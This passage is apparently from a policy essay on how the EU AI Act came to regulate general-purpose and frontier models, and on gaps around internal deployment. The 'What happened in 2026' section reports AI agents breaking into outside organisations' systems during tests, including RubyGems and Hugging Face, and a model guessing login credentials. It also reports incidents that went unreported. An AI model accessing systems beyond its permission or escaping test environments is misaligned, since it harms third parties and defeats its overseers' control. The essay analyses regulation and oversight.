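Parliament's parties had begun from different positions. The Greens and the Left proposed classing any system with undetermined uses as high-risk, which would have covered every general-purpose model. The centrist group Renew wanted the original developers to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) would have added risk management, data governance and transparency. The European Conservatives and Reformists wanted to exempt general-purpose systems, in much the same words as Slovenia had used. So the parties usually most concerned with discrimination made the strictest proposal for general-purpose models.

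By mid-January 2023, MEPs had recorded 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of them and civil society for 13%. Google had 28 meetings, while European Digital Rights had 11. Reporting was voluntary for most MEPs, so these figures are incomplete, and they cover the whole Act rather than general-purpose models alone.

In March 2023 the two MEPs steering the bill, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk if they wrote complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss of the EPP objected that this would classify many harmless activities as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counts 67 lobby meetings in March, the most of any month it covered that year.

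In April, a group of researchers with Gebru among its leaders replied to the companies. She made the distraction argument at a conference that summer. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) asked the EU to regulate these models from development onwards. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies behind it, published the brief. Mozilla Foundation counted 57 further signatories.

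Most of the best-known signatories were critics of present harms. They included the AI ethicist Abeba Birhane, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two staff members of the German group AlgorithmWatch, and Meredith Whittaker, who had left Google and now ran the Signal Foundation. But Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety issued the one-sentence statement on extinction the following month, also signed. So did Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, six people from the Centre for the Governance of AI (which works largely on advanced systems), and Häggström, who later complained in his essay about how ethicists treated the safety camp.

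The reasons Gebru and colleagues gave in the brief were almost all present harms. They wrote that general-purpose models produce hate speech against minorities and repeat phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data. Someone who adapts a model usually cannot inspect that data, so rules on the final product come too late. They criticized the Council's escape clause because a line in the instructions would let a wealthy developer pass its liability to customers. Perrigo quotes Whittaker's argument that an exemption would spare "the companies at the heart of the AI industry" from scrutiny of their most important choices.

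This counts about as strongly against the reverse claim as any evidence could. People who thought talk of extinction was a distraction campaigned to put legal duties on the developers of the most capable models, and people who feared extinction signed the same brief. The two groups agreed on whom to regulate, but not necessarily on what developers should look for. The brief doesn't mention weapons or loss of control, and the evaluation it describes in most detail is a test for bias. A law that followed it closely might have led developers to test thoroughly for stereotypes but not for virology capabilities.

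The two camps also had reason to disagree about scope. Gebru and colleagues warned against limiting the definition to chatbots and image generators. They wanted it to include more ordinary systems, such as a statistical model that a welfare office could adapt to allocate benefits. A regulator worried about catastrophe would start with the few most powerful models, while one worried about unfair benefit decisions would want to cover many more. Each additional model adds an opponent of the rules or takes up inspectors' time.

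In its position of June 2023, Parliament dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose systems as high-risk and instead created a category of foundation models, which are models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Their developers would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to disclose that their output came from AI and summarise their use of copyrighted training data.

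OpenAI supported the new category. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, after reading the company's 2022 white paper, said it "got what they asked for", according to International Business Times. Chander also complained that Parliament's text was much narrower than its earlier work on general-purpose systems, so the main rights network was criticising the model rules for covering too little. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the narrowing to lobbying. The timing fits, but Voss and others had objected for their own reasons, and a narrower category was an obvious compromise between the Greens and the conservatives.

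### Three governments against the tiers

Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate the final text in private meetings called trilogues. Google wrote in September 2023 that rules should apply only to the most capable foundation models, and only when they were deployed for high-risk uses. Microsoft preferred Parliament's text to the Council's, but wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models not placed on the market. That exemption would have covered a powerful model that its developer used only internally.

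Spain, which then held the presidency, proposed stricter duties for the more powerful models. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reports that negotiators had already agreed on this tiered approach when the three countries' governments turned against it. Euractiv (2023) reported that France led the opposition and Germany and Italy joined it. In November, MEPs walked out of a meeting with the member states' representatives because of a dispute over foundation models.

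Italy, France and Germany explained their position in an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They accepted rules for general-purpose systems, the finished products that people use, but not binding standards for the foundation models underneath. Developers would follow a code of conduct and publish a model card for each model, describing its size, intended use, limits, results on bias, and security testing. Breaking the code would bring no penalty at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and didn't correct the breaches, the EU could study the matter and then consider sanctions.

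Their stated reason was that they wanted rules under which "European players can emerge" in the global race. France had Mistral, founded that May, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a founding adviser to Mistral, said the Act's model rules in effect prohibited European large language models. The governments also opposed lighter rules for smaller companies. According to Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), they feared that customers would trust a small European supplier less if the strict rules applied only to its big American rivals.

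France had proposed duties for general-purpose systems only 18 months earlier. It held the presidency then and was supposed to seek a compromise, so that text may not have reflected what France wanted. The arrival of Mistral also gave France a domestic company to protect. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, attributed the three governments' change of mind to pressure from their own AI companies. The governments' paper contains no complaint that model rules would distract from discrimination.

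A parliamentary official told Euractiv that the three governments' paper was "a declaration of war". Groups from both camps also opposed the governments. ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reported that Amnesty International had urged them not to undermine the Act, and that its secretary general, Agnès Callamard, had called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* now argued openly from catastrophic misuse, saying that few other products could give people instructions for writing malware, building weapons or spreading pathogens. It also repeated the institute's older argument that biased training data would make later products more discriminatory whatever their makers did, and that small firms would bear the cost.

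The Commission then offered a weaker text that kept the tiers. According to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024), the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. Although the three governments had tried to keep general-purpose models out of the law, the deal gave every developer of such a model some duties, with lighter ones for open-source models and stricter ones for models posing systemic risk.

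### "Regulate uses, not the technology"

The opponents argued that the Act dealt with uses, so models did not fit its approach. Hardly any of them argued that catastrophic risk was unimportant. At a Commission meeting in March 2023, Microsoft asked for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to the minutes. Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023) reports that trade associations asked negotiators to concentrate on high-risk uses. That November, the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that "we need to regulate the applications and not the technology" so that Europe could play in AI's top league.

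The slogan got its respectability from the phrase "risk-based approach". In the 2021 draft, that phrase meant sorting systems by their intended use, although in ordinary speech a law based on risk could start with a model that explains how to grow a pathogen. BSA could therefore say that covering general-purpose AI would "overturn the Act's risk-based approach", even though everyone on the other side was complaining that the draft had missed a risk.

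A focus on present harms gave the slogan some of its force. The harms the Commission had in mind in 2021 happen when somebody uses a system to refuse a loan or reject an applicant, so it is easy to believe that the danger lies in the use. BSA's statement asked for "a framework that protects fundamental rights" while opposing duties on the developers of general models. In a dispute over copyright, DOT Europe's *AI Act*, a joint industry statement, called further disclosure duties out of place in a law "primarily focused on health, safety, and fundamental rights". Lobbyists could thus quote the Act's stated purposes to oppose additions to it. Agence Europe's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament* reports that industry groups also urged Parliament not to stray too far from the Commission's original 2021 text.

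This is the best support for premise 1(b) in these negotiations, but it is limited. Lobbyists borrowed a principle that came largely from product-safety law, and the campaigners who cared most about fundamental rights rejected it. European Digital Rights and the AI Now group replied that bias and leaked data begin in the model. The companies also raised concerns about costs, small firms, open-source software and competition with China. Even if the draft had never mentioned discrimination, Google would still have disliked the extra duties and Mistral would still have wanted to catch up with OpenAI.

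### Did alarm produce the model rules?

Some critics of the Act make the opposite complaint, that lawmakers paid too much attention to catastrophe. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an article in the European economic policy newsletter Silicon Continent, draws on a 2025 interview with Gabriele Mazzini, the principal author of the Commission's draft. According to the article, ChatGPT appeared a week before the Council was due to finish its position and created "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, calling for a six-month pause in AI development. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, warned Parliament about extinction. Lawmakers nearing the end of their terms then "bolted" a section on models onto a nearly finished law, when they could have started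 a separate one with proper preparation.

There is some evidence for this. In April 2023 a dozen MEPs published an open letter calling for new rules on a wider range of powerful AI. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) connects the letter to warnings that the technology could become dangerously powerful. The Act's tier for the most capable models also took shape only in 2023, after those warnings.

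The dates don't fit the rest of the story. The institute pointed out the gap in August 2021, Slovenia added its article that November, and France proposed duties in the first half of 2022, when few people outside the industry had heard of OpenAI. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, argues that ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore" but did not reveal it. Uuk and Mazzini each have an interest in their own version, since Uuk helped to shape the model rules and Mazzini wrote the draft that lacked them. Mazzini now doubts whether the law should regulate AI technology at all. Silicon Continent, which also dislikes the high-risk categories, concedes that they were in the draft long before ChatGPT.

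By the end of 2022, the Council had added general-purpose AI to its text in response to arguments about bias and supply chains, but had postponed the duties themselves. Separate, stricter duties for the most powerful models came only after a year in which ministers, MEPs and the Commission's president had heard a great deal about catastrophe. Alarm about catastrophe therefore probably helped produce the part of the Act that matters most for frontier risk. Campaigners against present harms had asked for duties on the same companies before the alarm began, and they were still asking when France, Germany and Italy tried to remove those duties.

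## What does the Act now require of frontier models, and what does it miss?

The AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The strictest of these rules prioritise pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control over discrimination, so the EU's main AI law now addresses the dangers of frontier models. However, the rules may not cover a model while its developer is still testing it or using it in-house. During tests in 2026, several models broke into other organisations' computers, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

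### Duties for all models and for the most capable

Article 53 requires a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to document how it trained and tested the model, and to give the documents to the authorities if they ask. The company must tell businesses that build on the model enough about its abilities and limits for them to comply with the Act. It must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training material. Developers who release a model and its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) under an open-source licence need not provide the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

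These documentation duties would help the start-up that builds a CV screener on someone else's model, because it would learn at least something about how the developer trained and tested the model. They would do little to stop the customer who wants to make a virus, since a developer can document a model thoroughly without ever testing its knowledge of virology.

The Act deals with that danger in a stricter tier for models with systemic risk. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products that other companies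 build on the model.

Developers in this tier must notify the Commission and evaluate the model, partly by attacking it as a malicious user would. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including any that come from the model's "development", a word in Springlex's copy of *Article 55* that is important in the dispute over testing. They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. They must also protect the model against theft and tampering, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists as an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

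### Working out the threshold

A model falls into the stricter tier if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has these if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed.

Developers can estimate the number of operations in advance by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words in the training text). The 6 is there because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

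6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24

This model is just under the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same text would reach 1.08 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply. Any later training counts too, because the Act refers to the cumulative amount.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on roughly 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.15 × 10^23 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Only the lighter duties would therefore probably apply to GPT-3, which the Future of Life Institute had used as its main example when it argued for these rules.

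The threshold is a shortcut, and both developers and the Commission can depart from it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer may show that a model above the threshold has no dangerous capabilities. Under *Article 51*, on the European Commission's site, the Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter tier, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It must change the threshold when advances in technology make this necessary. These powers allow the Commission to regulate small but capable models such as o1-mini, but somebody has to notice such a model first, and its developer has less reason to draw attention to it.

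### The Code of Practice puts catastrophe first

The Act leaves most of the detail on how to test for systemic risks to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who led the consensus paper on extreme risks, chaired one of the drafting groups. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI and Anthropic signed.

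The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company writes a framework explaining how it will find, measure and limit such risks, and what level of risk it will accept. For each model, it then identifies the risks, runs tests, estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be, and decides whether that risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. It describes all this in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office when it puts the model on the market.

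Every company that signs must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of whole populations or of people who make important decisions. This list is close to ideal for someone who worries about catastrophe. When assessing these risks, the company must consider whether the model could automate AI research, because a model that can improve its successors might make the other dangers arrive sooner.

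Campaigners for fundamental rights did worse. The code's first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Several politicians who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were narrowing the law. They had a strong textual argument, because the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to fundamental rights, and recital 110, in its explanatory preamble, mentions harmful bias and discrimination as well as weapons and loss of control.

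The final version gave them part of what they wanted. Companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for risks beyond the compulsory four, but they decide whether the risks they find are systemic. Suppose testers discover that a model gives women worse careers advice than men. The company has to consider the problem, but it can conclude that the risk isn't systemic because much weaker models have the same fault. By contrast, it must assess the risk from biological weapons in every case.

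This looks like a focus on catastrophic risk crowding out discrimination, rather than the other way round, though here too the evidence for a causal link is incomplete. The definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and a small, old model can be just as biased as a large, new one. The drafters could also assume that the Act's high-risk rules would deal with discrimination in hiring and lending, which is less reassuring now that the EU has postponed those rules. Whatever the drafters' reasons, the code makes it hard to argue that a focus on discrimination has pushed catastrophic risk out of the Act.

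### Powers since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only engage with companies informally. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office gained the power to compel them on 2 August 2026. The law firm WSGR lists five powers the authorities now have. They can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases they can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. They can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

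The Commission's powers escalate, starting with a request for documents. Even this first step is useful, because the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading reply without proving that the model was dangerous. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through Parliament, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but that the AI Office needs more money, expertise and political support. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

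Withdrawal and recall suit a model that the public can buy but are much less useful against one that only the developer's employees can reach. Another weakness, according to Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, is that a company can tell regulators it has shut down the offending model and moved on to a different one (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Pandit would like regulators to specify what they can require beforehand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has solved a safety problem.

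### Does the Act apply before release?

Developers often use their most capable models themselves before anyone else can. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why such use can be riskier than a public release. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model edit experimental code or start training runs. The chatbots customers use usually have more safeguards and far less access.

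Whether the Act covers internal deployment depends on several provisions that are hard to reconcile. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides.

The simplest argument that the Act covers AI systems used only inside a company is that it applies to providers who put a system "into service" in the EU, and it defines this to include supplying a system for the provider's "own use". An AI company that gives a new coding agent to its programmers in Dublin therefore seems to be putting a system into service, even if it never sells the agent. The definition of an AI system does not distinguish between employees and customers. It is less clear whether the Act applies if the company gives the agent only to staff in California, because nobody has settled what "own use in the Union" means.

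Another argument is that using a model internally counts as placing it on the market. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for "distribution or use" in the course of a commercial activity, and under EU guidance on other product laws, "commercial activity" is broad enough to include a firm's own business. Pistillo notes that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of one placed on the market.

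The Act's exception for some internal uses doesn't cover frontier models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer who builds a model into its own system is normally treated as placing the model on the market when it offers the system to others or puts it into service. The exception applies only if the company uses the model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to what it provides others, people's rights are unaffected, and the model has no systemic risk. The drafters evidently considered powerful models used inside companies and didn't want to exempt them all.

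Three other provisions support the case against coverage. Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before a company places it on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* cites both and concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company could argue that this exemption applies to an agent used only to help invent the next model.

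Pistillo proposes a way to reconcile these provisions. The Act could apply to an AI system, or to a general-purpose model built into one, once a company uses it internally, unless the company developed and used it solely for scientific research. The Act would arguably not cover work done before internal use, such as building and testing the model. So it would probably cover a coding agent that thousands of employees use every day, but might not cover the same agent during its first safety tests.

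Kwon and Casper also read the research exception narrowly. A model that a company intends to sell is hard to describe as made solely for science, even if researchers use it first. But the exception may give real scientists too little protection. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish a model alongside a paper could be liable under the Act, despite its stated commitment not to interfere with research.

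The Commission goes further than Pistillo, telling Tech Policy Press that developers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The word "development" in Article 55 supports this, as does the code, under which companies should continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But Pistillo separates the question of when duties begin for a model the Act covers from the question of whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. A company that keeps a model in-house permanently can argue that the early duties never began.

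### Three gaps inside the companies

Even if the Commission's reading prevails, regulators will still have trouble overseeing models that companies use internally. Kwon and Casper compared the Act and its code with Californian, New York and proposed federal legislation, and found three gaps in how these laws deal with internal deployment.

What the rules cover is often unclear, as the argument over research shows. A company that is unsure whether a rule applies can decide that it doesn't, and may not have to tell anyone of its decision.

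Rules designed for finished products also fit badly with systems that keep changing. A public model usually has a version number and a release date, but inside the company, engineers can retrain a model, connect it to the firm's code and let it direct other models within a week, all without a launch. The EU code requires a company to reassess the risks when a model's capabilities change materially, but the company decides what counts as material.

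The widest gap is in what regulators can learn about models used only inside a company. When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. None of this happens with a model that only employees use, so regulators depend on what the company tells them. The EU code requires a detailed Model Report when a company puts a model on the market. For an internal model, the main document is the company's general framework, which describes its procedures but doesn't have to describe that model. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans to regulators before testing a drug on people.

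### What happened in 2026

In May 2026, several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got into RubyGems, a public software library for the Ruby programming language. The site stopped registering new users for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the agents had used the site only to reach the internet, for harmless tasks. Independent security researchers said the agents had also tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

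In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, while OpenAI was running an internal evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and got into the systems of three outside organisations. In September, Google said that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing login details that it took to be part of the exercise.

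*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a Tech Policy Press article, cites experts who said the Hugging Face breach illustrated two dangers policymakers had long identified: losing control of advanced AI and using it for cyberattacks. Both are on the code's compulsory list. The EU had written rules about the right dangers, but it remained unclear whether those rules applied when the dangers appeared.

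The Act may apply differently to the two models in the Hugging Face attack. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had to meet all the stricter tier's duties for it and could not easily argue that the test was pre-release work. The unreleased model is a harder case because OpenAI could rely on the exclusions for testing and for models in development. On Pistillo's reading, that argument might succeed, because a company testing a model has not yet put it to use. The Commission could reply that a duty to assess risks from "development" means very little if the law excludes development.

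Article 2(8)'s exclusion for testing doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation that a company runs to gather data about whether a system works as intended and complies with the law. Hugging Face's servers were outside a laboratory or simulation, but the definition describes planned trials. Under a literal reading, the Act would apply to a company that deliberately tested an agent on the open internet, but might not apply to one whose agent escaped onto the internet by accident.

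The incidents also show how much regulators depend on companies for information. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (OpenAI did not report a security incident) found that OpenAI had told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but had filed no formal report on the RubyGems one. It also had not reported an episode in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised chat room. The public learned about the RubyGems incident from the independent researchers, four months after it happened.

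OpenAI may not have had to report the smaller cases. The Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which it defines by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. An agent's escape may not meet this definition if it does no damage, although anyone worried about loss of control would want to know about it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code asks for data on near misses, but only as part of a report that a serious incident has already triggered.

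### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, asking about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the breaches, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and demanded more. In a speech that month, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the office had begun enforcing the rules but did not name the companies. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, writes that she had already said one of the topics was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

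As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to do so, perhaps in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Under that theory, the Commission could accuse the companies of mishandling the development of dangerous models without having to argue that each test was itself a regulated activity.

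Legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far, and no court has ruled on it. The Commission has the better argument for models already on the market, but its argument is weaker for models the public has never been able to use. The duties had applied for almost a year when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, but the Commission gained the power to fine only afterwards, so OpenAI could challenge a penalty for events in May or July.

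### Where the gap comes from

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, calls the Act "product legislation", built on ideas such as placing something on the market and putting it into service. Kwon and Casper trace the gaps to the same tradition. Product law is based on the assumptions that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it, that the danger comes from outside users, and that regulators should step in when the product goes on sale. Those assumptions don't hold for a frontier model, which can get into another firm's network before its developer has decided whether to sell it.

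A focus on present harms probably made these assumptions easier to accept, since a biased hiring tool does no damage in the laboratory. This gives premise 1(b) of the reverse claim some support. But concern for rights also extended the Act to models used inside companies, because the exception for purely internal processes does not apply if a model affects people's rights.

The research exemption has a different origin. The Commission's 2021 draft, the version most focused on present harms, had no general exemption for research. Legislators added one during the negotiations to protect science and innovation. Microsoft had separately asked them to exempt models not placed on the market. Rights campaigners had complained that the Act covered too little, so they had little reason to want a wider exemption for developers.

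Senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the American federal bill in Kwon and Casper's comparison, in September 2025 to deal with some of the most extreme dangers. It directs officials to evaluate models for "scheming behavior" and "loss-of-control scenarios". Yet its penalties apply only when a company releases a system outside the organisation, so a company could use a dangerous model internally without penalty. A focus on present harms such as biased hiring tools can't explain this gap in a bill written to address extreme dangers. California's frontier law, by contrast, expressly covers catastrophic risks from internal use.

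Whether a law covers what a company does internally depends on the event that triggers its duties, not on whether it addresses present harms or catastrophe. The EU's data-protection law addresses present harms and applies even to personal data that a company uses entirely in-house, while a bill about catastrophe can fail to cover internal use. The AI Act's duties begin when a product arrives on the market, a trigger its drafters took from the rules for lifts and toys.

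## Did rules on present uses take staff and time from frontier oversight?

Premise 1(c) of the reverse claim is that work on present harms takes up regulators' staff and legislators' time, leaving too little for frontier models. The EU is a good place to check this because the AI Act required officials to prepare the rules for high-risk systems, such as CV screeners, while also overseeing the developers of the most capable models. The AI Office has been short of staff for that oversight. There is little evidence that work on the high-risk rules caused the shortage, although one Commission document does describe a trade-off between tasks.

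### How many people oversee frontier models?

In May 2024 the Commission said the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). But early in 2025, Axel Voss of the EPP counted about 85 people, of whom only about 30 worked on the AI Act, and called for more than 200. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* later reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year.

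In 2026 a Polish MEP asked Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, how many officials worked on advanced models. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen answered that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI Safety unit. The Commission's public description of the office, *European AI Office*, gives a total of more than 125, and Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in late July. The figures differ slightly, but 40 out of 140 and 36 out of 125 are both about 29%.

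Apart from a few advisers, the other 71% or so work in five units. One unit, Regulation and Compliance, works on the Act. The other four appear from their names to do different work: robotics research, innovation policy, "AI for Societal Good", and health. According to EUbusiness, their work includes funding research, encouraging companies to adopt AI, and projects on weather modelling and cancer diagnosis.

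Neither Virkkunen's answer nor the Commission's description of the office gives the number of people in Regulation and Compliance who work on high-risk systems, which would be the most useful figure for testing the reverse claim. Voss's count is the nearest substitute. If about 55 of the 85 staff in early 2025 weren't working on the Act, then promoting AI was the main competitor with frontier oversight for staff inside the office, well ahead of protecting people against biased hiring tools. Voss was arguing for a bigger office and gave round numbers, so this is only a rough guide.

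Some of the shortage came from unfilled posts. The post of head of AI safety was vacant from the office's opening in June 2024 until December 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. It was vacant throughout the drafting of the Code of Practice. When the Commission filled the post, the office still had no lead scientific adviser. These vacancies were a failure of recruitment, and work on discrimination can't have taken away people the Commission hadn't hired. The safety unit did attract some well-known specialists. Its first member was Jan Brauner, who had argued in 2023 that present and catastrophic harms share causes.

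Voss wrote that Britain's AI Safety Institute had more than 150 staff, all working on advanced AI, and Britain had no equivalent of the EU's high-risk rules to prepare. The difference in headcount doesn't show that preparing rules for uses such as CV screening took staff from frontier oversight, though a proponent of the reverse claim could argue that it did. Voss blamed the Commission's "lack of ambition", not the high-risk rules.

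### Late standards and long negotiations

The high-risk rules created a great deal of work, much of it for people outside the Commission. The Act requires, in general terms, that a CV screener have suitable training data and human oversight. Technical standards turn these requirements into procedures, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight, by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

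*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, gives these late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The other is that member states were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce those rules. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 countries had told the Commission who their single point of contact was, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business-news report.

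Both delays held up protection against present harms but not the frontier rules, because developers of frontier models can use the Code of Practice without waiting for the standards bodies. Independent experts took the code from a first draft to a final text in about eight months. Some experts might have been useful on either the code or the standards, since few people know how to test AI systems well. The amending regulation doesn't give the number of experts who worked on the standards, so we can't tell from it how much the two efforts competed.

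The Commission's legal staff had a similar imbalance of work. Its proposal for the amendments, sent to Parliament and the Council of the European Union in November 2025, listed 12 sets of guidelines that the Commission was preparing. Most concerned high-risk systems, such as how to classify them and how to monitor them after sale, and none was specifically about frontier models. The list is weak evidence for the reverse claim, though, because the Commission had already published its guidelines for general-purpose models in July 2025, and the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026.

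Promised guidance on the Act's research exemptions could also matter a great deal for frontier models. The Commission said it would work "with priority" on explaining these exemptions, which lawyers now dispute in the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its examples were medicines and medical devices, but a clear answer for a medical device company might also have helped to settle what an AI company must do before it tests an agent that can break into other people's computers.

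Legislators' time is harder to divide up. The last negotiating session on the original Act, in December 2023, was long partly because Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition by police in public places and governments wanted exceptions. But Euractiv reported that negotiators reached a provisional agreement on general-purpose models in the first round, before they adjourned with police use of AI still unresolved. That order is evidence against crowding out, because the facial recognition dispute didn't leave exhausted negotiators to rush the model rules at the end. The months of earlier argument about the model rules also came mainly from governments and companies that wanted weaker ones, and a shorter dispute over facial recognition wouldn't have changed their minds.

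### The 2026 amendments as a test

The amendments are close to a natural experiment. By late 2025 it was clear that the EU couldn't implement the whole Act on time, so legislators had to choose which parts to delay.

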